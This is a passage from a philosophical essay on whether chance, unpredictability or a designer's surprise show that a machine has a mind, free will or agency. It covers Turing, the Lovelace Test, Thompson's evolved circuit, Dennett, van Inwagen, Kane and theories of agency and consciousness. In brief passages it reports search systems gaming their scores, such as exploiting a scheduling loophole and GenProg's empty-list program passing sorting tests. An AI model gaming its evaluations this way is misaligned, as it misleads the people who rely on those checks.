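Systematic search is faster than random search in Turing's example. The only solution is 81, which counting reaches on the 31st try, whereas picking at random from the 149 candidates takes 149 tries on average if picks can repeat. Turing recommended random search for problems with many solutions, and he thought teaching was one of these because many forms of behaviour would satisfy the teacher.

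Turing treated random numbers as a search tool, not as a source of thought. He noted that people sometimes describe a machine with a random element as having free will, but he declined to use the phrase himself. An observer usually can't tell whether a machine has a random element, because choices based on the digits of π would look much the same.

Turing argued that when a machine learns, only its lesser, temporary rules change. This was his answer to the apparent paradox that learning changes a machine's rules, which are supposed to describe everything it will ever do. In gradient descent, for instance, the rule for updating the weights stays fixed while the weights change. Lovelace's objection that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do is still partly right about such a machine, because people order the learning procedure, though they don't order or necessarily know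 what the machine will learn.

Turing expected teachers to be largely ignorant of what goes on inside a learning machine, though they might still predict its behaviour to some extent. But he did not think less predictable machines would be more intelligent. He wrote that most programs would do something that looks senseless or random, and that intelligent behaviour presumably departs only slightly from the strict discipline of ordinary computation.

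### What it means to originate something

When a designer neither specified nor can explain a behaviour, whether the system originated it depends on what "originated" means. In a weak sense, the behaviour first appeared in the system and nobody put it there. Langton's ant, which consists of two rules and a grid, originates its highway in this sense. In a stronger sense, the system produced the behaviour through some understanding of its own. A designer's failure to explain the behaviour is not evidence of that understanding, and assuming that the system has it would be assuming the conclusion.

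Turing compared the stronger sense to a reaction in a pile of nuclear fuel. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing. He thought most human minds are like the small pile, since an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply, while a few minds turn one idea into a whole theory. He wondered whether a machine could do the same, but admitted that the analogy was not a convincing argument.

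Turing thought animal minds were very definitely like the small pile. If he was right, a dog can have a mind without originating much, so originality isn't necessary for a mind. The ant's highway suggests that originality in the weak sense isn't sufficient either.

### The Lovelace Test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, tried to turn Lovelace's objection into a test. They complained that the Turing Test encourages trickery, because programmers can pass it by fooling the judges and know that this is all they have done. Their alternative depends on whether the designer can account for the machine's output. As Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, states it, an artificial agent *a*, designed by *h*, passes if and only if it meets three conditions:

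- *a* outputs *o*.
- *a* produces *o* through processes that it can repeat, and not through a fluke hardware error.
- *h*, or someone with the same knowledge and resources as *h*, cannot explain how *a* produced *o*.

Bringsjord and his co-authors attribute to Lovelace the view that people should believe computers have minds only when computers originate things. This makes origination a requirement, but it doesn't imply that every computer that originates something has a mind, just as a rule that only adults may vote doesn't imply that every adult may.

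In an interview with Mind Matters (2020), Bringsjord said a novel of the right sort would get his attention. He would then check that nobody had stored any of it in the machine beforehand. This standard is demanding, but the three conditions do not include the novel's quality.

Riedl reports the criticism that no machine can pass the Lovelace Test, because anyone with the resources to build a machine could also explain its output, given enough time. If the machine learns, they could work out which data led to the output. The tone circuit makes this criticism less certain. Thompson and his colleagues had the complete genotype, the circuit's ancestors and the chip itself, but could not confirm which physical change in the silicon distinguishes a long pulse from a short one. A critic can always say that the team needed more time, but then no failure to explain a machine could count against the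 criticism.

### Whether the tone circuit passes

The circuit produces its output repeatedly, at least on its own chip and over a temperature range of about 10 °C. It relies on unusual physical effects, but a hardware fluke would not give the right answer every time. If an explanation must describe the physical mechanism completely, Thompson can't give one, so the circuit passes the test.

The circuit fails the test if Thompson only has to explain how it came about, because he can say that mutation supplied the variants and selection kept the best. It also fails if *a* is the whole evolutionary system and *o* is the circuit, since he wrote the algorithm and can explain each of its operations.

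Even if the circuit passes, it still outputs only one of two voltages, which is what Thompson asked for. The novelty is in the wiring, which the circuit did not choose. Few people would attribute a mind to 32 cells on these grounds, so if the circuit passes, the test is a poor way to detect minds.

The test's result can also change when people learn or forget how a machine works, which can't affect whether the machine has a mind. If a physicist confirmed how the silicon stores the length of a pulse, the circuit would stop passing, although nothing in it had changed. A program might start passing if its designer lost all their notes and forgot how it worked.

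### Whether a random generator would help

A machine still fails the test if its designer adds random numbers from a pseudo-random generator, because the designer can record the seed, replay the run and explain every step.

If a machine takes its random numbers from a physical source, such as radioactive decay, and nobody records them, it can reproduce an output only by luck. It may then fail the requirement that its processes be repeatable. If someone does record the numbers, the designer has everything needed to explain the output. One could say that the machine repeats the process even when the result differs. But then the designer can explain that the machine produced the output by drawing at random from a known range, even though nothing explains why it drew one value and not another.

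Turing described how a digital computer could use random numbers to pass for a differential analyser, a machine that works with continuous quantities and gives slightly inexact answers. When asked for π, the computer would choose at random between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with a 55% chance of 3.14. An interrogator would have difficulty telling the two machines apart. The random numbers make the digital computer less predictable, and here also less accurate, but they don't give it any new ability.

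### Changes to the test

*Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) suggests that generative models, which learn from data without an expert's rules, come closer to passing the test than earlier systems did. The paper adds a requirement that the system distinguish itself from others, including its creator, and claim the idea as its own. This requirement at least concerns the machine rather than the designer's knowledge. But any program can print "this was my idea", so the test would need a way to tell real self-recognition from a stored sentence.

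Riedl drops the condition about explanation. In his version, a human evaluator asks for a type of work and sets constraints on it. In one of his examples, the evaluator asks for a story in which aliens abduct a boy, and a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee rejects demands that would be unrealistic for an average person. The evaluator adds a constraint after each success and stops at the first failure. The system's score is the average number of challenges it passes per evaluator, so a system that passes three with one evaluator, five with another and seven with a third scores 5.

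Riedl's test can be used to compare systems, though he sets no score at which a system counts as intelligent. A success would still surprise a sceptical evaluator, but the evidence of intelligence is that the system met the constraints. A system that always met them would score very well, even if it no longer surprised anyone.

### Harvey and Thompson at the pub

In *Evolving A Conscious Machine*, a 1998 *Discover* article, the journalist Gary Taubes describes a pub lunch at which Harvey and Thompson disagreed about machine consciousness. Harvey argued that people can't judge the question without prejudice, because experience has taught them that humans are conscious and machines are not.

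He gave the example of someone crossing a road. If a car-sized stone tumbled down a hillside, the person would keep much further away from it than from a car approaching at the same speed, because they assume the car has a driver who wants to avoid them.

Harvey thought that people find it hard to imagine a conscious self in an ordinary machine because they can analyse its circuit diagrams and programs. If someone evolved a robot that appeared to act consciously and whose workings were as unfathomable as a brain's, people would be "forced much more easily" into attributing consciousness to it.

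Thompson did not want to discuss this question. "I don't think the work I'm doing says anything about it", he told Taubes, and he warned that extending such results to humans leads to "philosophically dodgy areas". He later said that evolving a conscious machine might be possible, but that it would take a very long time and nobody knows how to do it.

The evidence from Thompson's circuit supports his view. The circuit tells long pulses from short ones and does nothing that people normally treat as a sign of consciousness. Like a brain, it is hard to analyse, but so are many other things.

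### A stronger version of Harvey's argument

Harvey was talking about a robot that acts as if it were conscious, a much stronger case than a tone detector. His lecture abstract *No Hard Feelings* (Harvey, 2012) gives a further reason for using evolution. He expected humans to be hopeless at designing minds like their own, much as a nematode worm with 300 neurons would have little insight into how it works. Evolution needs only clear tests for abilities such as goal-seeking, learning, memory and communication, not a designer with insight. Harvey saw no barrier in principle to evolving any behaviour that people can define and test.

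Together, these remarks make a better argument than the one from surprise. Nobody can observe another person's feelings, so people rely heavily on behaviour to judge whether others are conscious. If a machine behaved the same way, many would still refuse to call it conscious because they could see the mechanism. That is a bad reason, since a complete explanation of the brain would not show that humans are unconscious. People could not follow the mechanism of an evolved robot, so they would not be tempted to use it as a reason.

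In this version, the robot's behaviour is the evidence for consciousness. The difficulty of analysing the robot only removes the bad objection that understanding a machine's mechanism is a reason to deny that it is conscious. If that objection fails, not understanding the mechanism is no reason to attribute consciousness either. The case for consciousness would be equally strong for a robot with the same behaviour and a complete circuit diagram.

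Behaviour may not be enough to show a mind either. People share a body plan and an evolutionary history, which gives them another reason to think that similar behaviour in other people has similar causes. Harvey told Taubes that the "special-purpose tricks" of evolved machines may have little in common with those of humans.

Rapaport (2026) argues that, for language models, whether people take a model to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence "really is". This may be right about the social consequences, but what people come to believe about a machine can still be false. Harvey thought it made little sense to ask whether a machine that acts conscious really is conscious.

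### Smoke alarms and sunsets

Harvey explained why in a comment on his 2012 lecture. He used "conscious" with a number for any kind of awareness that someone can test. A smoke alarm is conscious of smoke in one numbered sense, and an alarm clock is conscious of time in another. The owner can take either back to the shop if it doesn't work. He used "conscious" with an asterisk for subjective feeling, such as enjoying a red sunset. No test can detect this, so he considered it meaningless to try to build it into a robot, or to discuss whether a horse, a dog or a robot has it.

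He believed that the puzzle about subjective feeling comes from a confusion of language, and compared it to a joke proof that a horse has three tails. The joke usually goes that no horse has two tails, and one horse has one more tail than no horse, so one horse has three. One commenter replied that we can use logic to find the joke's exact mistake, which is to treat "no horse" as the name of a horse with two tails. Nobody has found a similar mistake in the idea of subjective feeling.

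Other commenters thought the numbered senses were too broad. One argued that a smoke alarm responds to smoke just as a billiard ball responds to being hit, so under those senses almost everything would be conscious of something. Another cited the philosopher John Searle's distinction between two meanings of "subjective". A pain is subjective because it exists only for the person who feels it, but it can still be an objective fact that the person is in pain. If so, whether a dog or a robot feels anything is a meaningful question, though a hard one to answer.

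Neither of Harvey's senses of consciousness supports the argument from surprise. If consciousness is something people can test, the evidence for it is that the machine passes the test, and an owner surprised by an alarm's behaviour would return it as faulty. If consciousness is a feeling that nobody can test, the designer's surprise can't be evidence of it either.

### Dice, weather and predictable people

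A machine can be unpredictable because of chance, complexity or the observer's ignorance, and none of these requires a mind. Dice are the usual example of chance. Nobody can reliably name the next throw of a fair die, although 600 throws will give about 100 sixes, and nobody concludes that the die has a mind. (Someone who could measure the throw precisely enough might predict it, so a die is partly an example of ignorance too.)

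Unpredictability can evidently make people see a mind where there is none, as with the weather. The weather is unpredictable mainly because it is complex. Forecasters know the physical laws, but small errors in their measurements grow until the forecast is useless. Turing gave the example that moving a single electron by a billionth of a centimetre could decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. According to the blog post *How hard is the hard problem*, most people are inclined to see the weather as an agent with intentions, although this is known to be false.

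Turing thought that digital machines avoid this problem because their states are distinct and an observer can know them exactly. An observer of a neural network needs that exact knowledge, because training is very sensitive to the initial weights.

Stein and Raidl identify two more features that make training hard to understand. Training involves feedback, since each update depends on weights that earlier updates produced, and the same network develops differently on different data. Both features are also common in complex natural systems, and neither suggests that those systems think.

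Turing used a small program on the Manchester computer to show how ignorance can make a machine unpredictable. Given a sixteen-figure number, the program returned another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to work out from these results what it would return for new numbers. Someone with a copy of the program could calculate the answer.

Taubes describes a similar surprise with one of Thompson's evolved circuits. The circuit had come to depend on the activity of the desktop computer running the experiment, and it failed when Thompson slightly changed the computer's program during a public demonstration. Anyone unaware of this influence would not have known why the circuit failed.

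People can be predictable too. A colleague may order the same lunch every day, and most drivers stop at red lights, but nobody doubts that they have minds. A commenter on Harvey's lecture mentioned patients with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed. These patients may do nothing that could surprise an observer.

Surprise could still be weak evidence of a mind if systems with minds were more likely to cause it than systems without them. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that a machine has a mind, and that it would surprise its designer 90% of the time if it had one and 60% of the time if it did not. After a surprise, the chance rises only to about 1.5%. If machines without minds were equally likely to surprise their designers, the surprise would not change the chance at all.

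### Predicting behaviour from beliefs and goals

In a talk abstract published by Goldsmiths, Harvey asked whether evolution might produce robots that "really want to do things" rather than merely go through the motions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed deciding such questions with what he called the intentional stance, which relies on successful prediction. This is almost the opposite of the argument from surprise, which relies on a designer's failure to predict what the machine would do.

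Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and the system's exact state. The design stance assumes that the system will do what it was built to do, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring at the set time. The intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent. The observer works out what the system should believe and want in its situation, then predicts that it will do whatever best achieves its goals given its beliefs. In Dennett's view, a system has beliefs and goals if this method reliably predicts its behaviour across a wide range of situations.

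In one of Turing's sample questions for the imitation game, the interrogator has only a king left on the chessboard, and the other player has a king and a rook and can give checkmate in one move. Anyone who assumes the player knows the rules and wants to win can predict the move, without knowing whether the player is a person or a machine.

Harvey's example of the road fits Dennett's account well. The pedestrian attributes a mind to the driver because doing so helps them predict that the car will not swerve towards them. The stone is harder to predict, and nobody thinks it has a mind.

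Predicting behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals does not work for a die. After a throw of four, someone could say the die wanted a four, but this would not help predict the next throw. Adding random numbers to a machine's behaviour makes that behaviour harder to predict in this way, unless the goal itself calls for variety, as when a player of rock, paper, scissors tries to be unpredictable.

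A mind can still surprise people. A chess novice can't predict a grandmaster's next move but can predict that the grandmaster will win. Surprise may seem like a sign of intelligence because strong players win with moves that weaker players can't predict.

Thompson's search reached a predictable goal by unpredictable means, but the finished circuit did not adjust to keep meeting that goal when conditions changed. A driver who finds the road blocked takes another route, whereas the circuit made errors when Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C and did not correct them. Saying that the circuit wants to report the tone predicts no more than calling it a tone detector, and explaining its errors requires physics.

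Dennett's intentional stance is more useful for the search that found the scheduling loophole. A researcher who assumes that the search "wants" a high score will expect it to exploit any missing check, while one who assumes that it "wants" to schedule every transaction will be surprised by the result. Dennett's account gives some support for attributing the goal of a high score to the search, but only because doing so makes its behaviour less surprising.

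Critics object that a description can be useful for prediction without being true. A commenter on Harvey's lecture imagined a stack of papers containing a written reply to every possible question, which might respond just like a person. Nobody could make such a stack, because a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^60 possible sequences of just 20 words. If it did exist, the intentional stance would predict its answers very well, but many people would still deny that it believed anything.

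Dennett's test also concerns beliefs and goals, and many philosophers think a system could have these without feeling anything. Dennett rejected the idea that feeling is something separate, left over once science has explained everything a mind can do.

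## Chance, freedom and agency

A die is unpredictable without having a mind, but some philosophers think that free will requires chance. Libertarians about free will believe that people choose freely only if the past and the laws of nature leave the choice open. Compatibilists believe that a choice can be free even if the past fixed it. If libertarians are right, a program that gets its random numbers from a seed can't choose freely, because the seed fixes what it will do. Giving the program a source of real chance might seem to remove this obstacle.

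### The replay argument

Peter van Inwagen, himself a libertarian about free will, devised a well-known argument that chance does not help explain it. Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* quotes the argument from a paper he published in 2000. Alice must choose between lying and telling the truth, and nothing in the past settles which she will do. After she chooses, God returns the universe to the moment before her choice and lets events run again, a thousand times. Counting the original choice, Alice tells the truth 493 times and lies 508 times. Van Inwagen thinks anyone watching would become convinced that the outcome of the next replay is a matter of chance.

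Lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame set out the remaining steps of the argument. If it is random whether Alice lies on replay 5,087, it was also random whether she lied the first time, because the first time was no different. God's later replays can't have changed what the original choice was like. Her original choice was therefore random, and so not free.

A fair coin might produce van Inwagen's figures. In 1,001 tosses, the number of heads has a standard deviation of about 16, and 493 is only 7.5 below the average. But the argument assumes that Alice's choices behave like coin tosses. *The replay argument against agential control* (Pruss, 2022) considers three possibilities: the share of one choice might settle at a number strictly between 0 and 1, as van Inwagen assumes, Alice might choose the same way every time, or the share might never settle. A program that uses random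 numbers normally has a fixed probability of each choice, so it fits van Inwagen's assumption better than a person might.

### Replaying a program

Suppose a program draws a random number between 0 and 1, then tells the truth if the number is below 0.5 and lies otherwise. With the same seed, every run gives the same answer. With a fresh seed each time, about half the answers are true. The fixed seed leaves the program no alternative, while the fresh seed makes the outcome depend on a number unrelated to any reason for telling the truth or lying.

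In van Inwagen's thought experiment, God restores the universe to an earlier state and lets it replay. This is not quite the same as rerunning a program with a fresh seed, because God would restore the original seed with the rest of the past, and the program would repeat its choice in every replay. The replays could differ only if the program used a source that the past does not fix, such as radioactive decay on the standard interpretation of quantum physics.

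A physical source of randomness would meet the libertarian's demand for an open choice, but it would put the program in Alice's position, where the choice looks like luck. Shabo's "Assimilation Argument", in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, is that libertarians have no plausible way to distinguish the undetermined actions they call free from openly randomised outcomes that nobody would call free. When a program consults a radiation counter before it answers, its answer is clearly an openly randomised outcome. The program would still not count as free, but because of luck instead of a fixed past.

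A language model is a slightly different case, because its probabilities depend on its training and the prompt. If it assigns a 70% probability to a truthful answer, about 70% of its answers over many random seeds will be true. This figure describes the model and could be useful, but any single answer still depends on the draw. Further training might raise the figure to nearly 100%, which would remove most of the luck and variety.

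People with firm principles may choose the same way every time, yet they don't seem less free. Dennett's example was Martin Luther, who reportedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when the Church asked him to withdraw his criticism. List (2024) replies in *Can AI systems have free will?* that Luther could have done otherwise, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. On either reading, Luther would not have been freer if a random number had occasionally made him recant.

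### Kane's two efforts

The libertarian philosopher Robert Kane tried to show that an undetermined choice can still be the agent's own doing. In his main example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees someone being attacked in an alley. She wants both to help and to get to the meeting. Kane suggests that she tries to do both, and that the conflict creates indeterminism in her brain, which acts as noise that could make either effort fail. Whether she stops to help or walks on, she has succeeded at something she was trying to do, for her own reasons.

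Kane compares this to a man who swings his arm at a glass table. Even if it is undetermined whether the glass will break, he can't blame chance when it does, because he was trying to break it. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can be responsible for an undetermined result, but it is less convincing against the replay objection. The woman would help in some replays and walk on in others, and nothing about her would explain the difference. Kane accepts that such choices are partly arbitrary, since her reasons do not settle the matter beforehand.

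A programmer could imitate the noise by adding random delays to two procedures and using the result of whichever finishes first. By Kane's standard, this would be a free choice only if the program had its own reasons for wanting each result, and adding random delays doesn't give it any.

### Chance proposes and the agent selects

In *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want* (1978), Dennett looked for a better place for chance in an account of free will. He first imagined a person who answers ten easy questions, such as whether fish swim, by pressing either a button or a pedal. Once a minute, a device driven by radioactive decay determines which of the two the person must use. The answers are easy to predict, even though nobody can predict whether the person's hand or foot will move. Chance in a person's movements therefore need not make their actions unintelligible.

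This example would not satisfy a libertarian, because the chance is outside the person. In Dennett's next example, a shopper facing hundreds of identical cans of soup might pick one by an undetermined process in the brain. But being free to choose between cans is of little use if the shopper isn't free to choose between buying and stealing.

Dennett's final proposal has two stages. A "consideration-generator", whose output is partly undetermined, brings relevant thoughts to mind. The agent then rejects some, weighs the rest and decides. In his example, Jones has a week to choose between jobs at Swarthmore and the University of Chicago. Six considerations, A to F, occur to her, and on balance they favour Swarthmore. After accepting that job, she thinks of a seventh, G, which would have made her choose Chicago.

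If there were a 30% chance that G would occur to Jones in time, she would choose Chicago in about 30% of replays, a pattern much like Alice's. Unlike in Alice's case, chance would operate before the choice, by affecting which thoughts occurred to her. In every replay, her choice would still follow from the considerations she had in mind. Dennett thought it would be insane to want a coin toss after deliberation had ended.

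Jones also has some control over how much luck is involved. If G has a 10% chance of occurring to her on each day of thinking, the chance that she has thought of it is 10% after one day and 52% after seven. Deciding when to stop thinking is part of the choice, and Dennett thought that such decisions often contribute more to people's sense of freedom than the final decision does.

He also argued that the model suits people who must act before they can consider everything, and that it lets moral education make certain considerations more likely to occur to people without fixing every decision. In his view, it also explains why people feel that their decisions are their own work, just as someone who constructs a geometry proof can claim more credit than someone who completes a long division.

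At the end of the essay, Dennett admitted that the model does not need physical chance. The generator only has to be patternless, so a computer's deterministic random number generator would work as well. The considerations could even depend on what Jones had for breakfast. Dennett also doubted that any study of the brain could distinguish a deterministic generator from an indeterministic one. So if the model does give people a kind of freedom, a deterministic generator started from a seed is enough to provide it.

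This is why the model is unlikely to satisfy libertarians who insist on an open future. Kane objected that in models of this type the agent does not control which considerations occur, and that once they have occurred, the rest may be determined. The Information Philosopher, a website that favours two-stage models, traces the idea to William James in the nineteenth century. Its *What if Libertarians Had Accepted What Dan Dennett Gave Them in 1978?* complains that libertarians, led by Kane, largely ignored the proposal.

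### How far deliberation resembles evolution

Dennett's generator resembles mutation, and the agent's assessment resembles selection. In both cases, candidates arise by chance, and a less random process determines which of them matter. Moral education also has a counterpart, because a designer can change which mutations are likely by choosing a different encoding or using a language model to propose them.

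The similarity does not extend to the selector. Jones weighs considerations by what they mean for her own plans, and she can ask herself whether those plans are worth pursuing. Thompson's algorithm ranked circuits by a number he had defined, and it had no means of evaluating that measure. Jones also combines several considerations into one argument, whereas selection compares whole candidates. She can reject a bad idea before acting on it, while an evolutionary algorithm has to build and test each candidate to find out how good it is.

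For the same reason, the model doesn't make an evolutionary search a free agent. Dennett's account of authorship depends on an intelligent selector, and he assumed from the start that Jones was one. Anyone who applies the account to a machine must first show that the machine has reasons of its own.

### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), propose a test that does not depend on free will. They looked for what earlier definitions had in common and found the idea of a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, within an environment. This gives three conditions, which they consider necessary and jointly sufficient:

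- Individuality: the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings, so that no observer has to draw the boundary.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is an active source of what happens between it and its environment, though not necessarily all the time.
- Normativity: the system regulates this activity by norms that come from its own organisation, so it can fail by its own standard.

A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three. Its metabolism builds the membrane that separates it from the water, it drives its own movement, and sugar is good for it because its metabolism would stop without food.

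Barandiaran and colleagues also describe cases that meet only two conditions. A kitten is an individual and needs to be warm, but when its mother warms it, she is the one acting. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual whose own body produces the tremors, but the tremors follow no norm, so they are not actions. Similarly, movement produced by a machine's built-in random source can start inside the machine, with nobody outside controlling it, and still not be an action.

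The asymmetry condition is the hardest to state, because a system and its environment always affect each other. The researchers write this mutual influence as two equations:

dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

Here S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and each changes in a way that depends on both. F and G also depend on a set of background conditions, Q. The asymmetry comes from a third equation, which holds only for some period of time:

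Δp = H(S)

It means that the system's own state changes p, one of the conditions in Q. Someone diving from a cliff and someone falling off it move through the air in almost the same way, both dominated by gravity. But the diver's muscles changed one of the conditions, contact with the ground, that had kept gravity from dominating. The researchers acknowledge a weakness here, because the modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition or as part of the state.

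On one account, researchers should not treat a system as a model of agency if it satisfies only norms imposed from outside, such as an externally fixed function to be optimised. This applies to most evolved and trained systems, and on this account a fitness function or a training error can't give a system norms of its own, however surprising the result.

One could object that the standard is too biological, because it would deny agency to a robot that pursued its tasks with great skill but did nothing to maintain itself. Barandiaran and colleagues reply in part that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, since the self-sustaining processes could be habits or patterns of brain activity instead of metabolism. They also don't expect their definition to fit every legitimate use of the word.

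### Functions that come from selection

The philosopher Ruth Millikan describes another way norms can arise without a designer's intention. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), she argues that a part's history gives it a "proper function". A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. Its function is to pump, because earlier hearts helped their owners survive and reproduce by pumping, which is why there are hearts today. The sound played no such role. A diseased heart that can't pump still has this function, so it counts as defective.

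Several cells in Thompson's circuit had no wire to the output, but the circuit worked badly without them. If their influence helped the circuit's ancestors score well, they have a function on Millikan's account, even though no designer gave them one.

The same historical account gives an awkward result when a program exploits a loophole. Selection kept GenProg's empty-list program because it passed the sorting tests, so passing them is its function. It performs that function perfectly and is defective only by the standard of the people who wanted a sorted list. A history of selection can therefore create a norm, but when a designer controls the selection, the score determines the norm, not the designer's intention.

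The best-known objection comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which lightning happens to create an exact copy of a living man. The copy's heart pumps blood, but on Millikan's account it has no function because it has no history of selection. Similarly, one of the 50 random strings at the start of Thompson's experiment could have matched the final circuit in all 1,800 bits, though the chance was negligible. That circuit would have distinguished the two tones just as well, but on Millikan's account none of its cells would have had a function.

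Defenders of the account can accept this result. A perfect forgery of a banknote is not money, because it has the wrong history, and functions may depend on history in the same way. The implication that a new trait has no function at first is harder to accept. The first ancestor of Thompson's circuit that responded to frequency had a useful new ability, but on this account its response acquired a function only after selection had copied it because of that ability.

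Another objection is that people can identify functions without knowing any history. In 1628, more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory, the physician William Harvey explained what the heart does. Robert Cummins argued in 1975 that the function of a part is what it contributes to an ability of the larger system. By that definition, the heart of Davidson's copy would have a function. But almost anything could then have a function if someone picked a suitable ability to explain, and it would be harder to say why a heart that can't pump is defective.

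Even if Millikan is right, a function is not enough for agency. Hearts have functions, but they are not agents.

### Five systems compared

The table applies both accounts to systems with very different amounts of chance in their history. The last column gives the function each system would have on Millikan's account if training counts as a form of selection.

| System | Individuality | Action on the environment | Norms of its own | Function from selection |
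|---|---|---|---|---|
| A die | No: it holds together without doing anything | No: the thrower sets it moving | No: no throw is better or worse for it | To give fair throws, because makers copy dice that do |
| Thompson's circuit | No: Thompson drew its boundary, and an outside supply powers it | Barely: it outputs a voltage but can't change how it receives the tones | No: the fitness function set the standard, and errors don't affect the circuit | To separate two tones, because ancestors that did so left more copies |
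| Ofria's organisms | Partly: they copy themselves, but the system stores and runs them | Partly: they perform tasks that gain them computing time | Partly: copying decides which lines of descent last, but no organism has to repair itself | To avoid copying on the test inputs, because this saved ancestors from deletion |
| The evolutionary process | No: a programmer defines it, and a computer runs it | Barely: it changes the candidates by a fixed routine | No: the designer supplies the score | To find high scores, because programmers reuse methods that do |
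| A language-model agent | No: developers and servers maintain it, whatever it does | Partly: it can use tools and revise plans, but usually starts from a request | No: training and instructions supply its goals | To produce the kinds of output that training rewarded |

Every system in the table has a function, even the die, so having one is little evidence of agency. The three conditions distinguish the systems better. Ofria's organisms come closest to meeting them, because no one wrote a fitness function for them and their own copying affected whether their descendants survived. They are still far from a bacterium, because a stored program stays in memory even if it does nothing, whereas a bacterium would soon die.

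Chance doesn't explain any of the partial successes in the table. The die is the most random system there and meets none of the conditions, although random numbers helped some of Ofria's organisms survive his test. Some of the answers are debatable. For example, if a language-model agent had to earn the money for its own servers, its actions would affect whether it continued to exist, and the case for individuality and norms would be stronger.

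### Functional free will

Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, argues that some agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and the means to carry out plans have "functional free will". On his account, whether an agent has it depends on how an observer can best explain the agent's behaviour.

His approach builds on Dennett's intentional stance and List's three conditions for free will. To have free will, an entity must be an intentional agent, which acts towards goals based on states such as beliefs and desires. It must sometimes have alternative courses of action, and it must control its actions, meaning that its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does.

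List compares these three conditions with the distinctions that judges make. A person who plans a crime normally meets all three, while a sleepwalker who causes harm does not. List explicitly rejects unpredictability and the use of an indeterministic algorithm as tests, and he thinks unpredictability isn't even helpful for free will.

One of Martela's two examples is Voyager, a language-model agent that plays the building game *Minecraft*. Voyager proposes its own next task, writes a program for it, checks the result and stores successful programs to reuse. Suppose it has a stone pickaxe and could either mine iron or look for food. An observer who knows its goal and inventory can often explain which it does. The goal made a difference if a different one would have led Voyager to do something else. According to The Debrief, Martela thinks referring to goals is the only viable way to explain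 such behaviour.

His other example, an assassin drone called Spitenik, is fictitious, so it can show what his conditions imply but isn't evidence about an existing machine. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports his practical conclusion that developers pass on their own moral convictions to AI and need to know enough moral philosophy to do this well.

This argument does not rely on chance. Voyager's language model can use random numbers to choose its words, but if an engineer fixed the seed, the same goals, options and plans would still explain what it did.

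The argument depends on whether a good explanation is enough to establish agency. List notes that many people would find Dennett's account too close to saying that agency depends on the observer. He suggests treating a successful explanation as evidence of a real capacity rather than as its definition, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. On this weaker reading, further facts about how the system works could still overturn the conclusion.

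### The case against language models as agents

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies the three conditions for agency from 2009 to language models and denies that they are autonomous agents, for three reasons. A model does not produce or maintain itself. Its norms come from an error function and human feedback, both external to its operation. It starts from a prompt, so it is not the source of the interaction.

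Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model can partly meet the asymmetry condition for agency, which requires a system to be a source of its own activity, when engineers add memory, planning, tools and self-evaluation. With these additions, the model's earlier output shapes what it does later. They still conclude that the system is not an agent, because it has neither individuality nor norms of its own. They describe its text as "purpose-structured" because the model learned from writing that people produced for purposes.

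They write that a model never realises its mistakes unless someone prompts it to look for them. This evidence is now weaker, because models trained to reason at length often correct themselves unprompted partway through an answer. Self-correction affects what the models can do more than where their norms come from, because training rewarded the correct answers it helps to produce.

Martela's conclusion conflicts less than it appears to with that of Barandiaran and colleagues. He claims that goals and choices best explain what certain agents do, while they claim that these goals are not the system's own, because nothing is at stake for it if it fails. Both claims could be true of Voyager. The remaining disagreement is about whether free will requires goals of one's own in this demanding sense. People also get many of their goals from their parents, employers and evolutionary history, so an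 outside origin can't be a sufficient objection. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that social norms can come from outside, but they require that a person adopt them and be affected by failure.

### Indicators of consciousness

A system could meet List's conditions without feeling anything, so consciousness needs separate evidence. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, surveys scientific theories of consciousness and derives 14 "indicator properties" that researchers can look for in a system's design. A shorter article from 2025, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, uses the same method.

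The 14 indicators do not include unpredictability or a designer's surprise. Some concern how information moves through the system, such as global workspace theory's indicator of a limited-capacity workspace whose contents are available to many specialised parts. Another indicator is a model of the system's own attention. The indicator for agency is learning from feedback and selecting outputs to pursue goals, especially when the system responds flexibly to competing goals.

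The closest any indicator comes to randomness is a mention of "noisy" perception. This indicator comes from a theory that the brain must judge whether its sensory activity reflects the outside world, imagination or noise. Noise makes this judgment necessary, and a companion indicator requires a monitor that can tell reliable perceptions from noise. Adding random numbers to a camera's signal would supply the noise but not the monitor.

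The indicators rest on the assumption that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. Butlin, Long and colleagues adopt this as a working hypothesis, and anyone who thinks consciousness requires a living body will reject it. In 2023 they concluded that no existing AI system was a strong candidate for consciousness, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building systems with the indicator properties. The assessment depends on what a system computes now, so it would be the same whether an engineer designed the system, gradient descent trained it or random mutations produced it.
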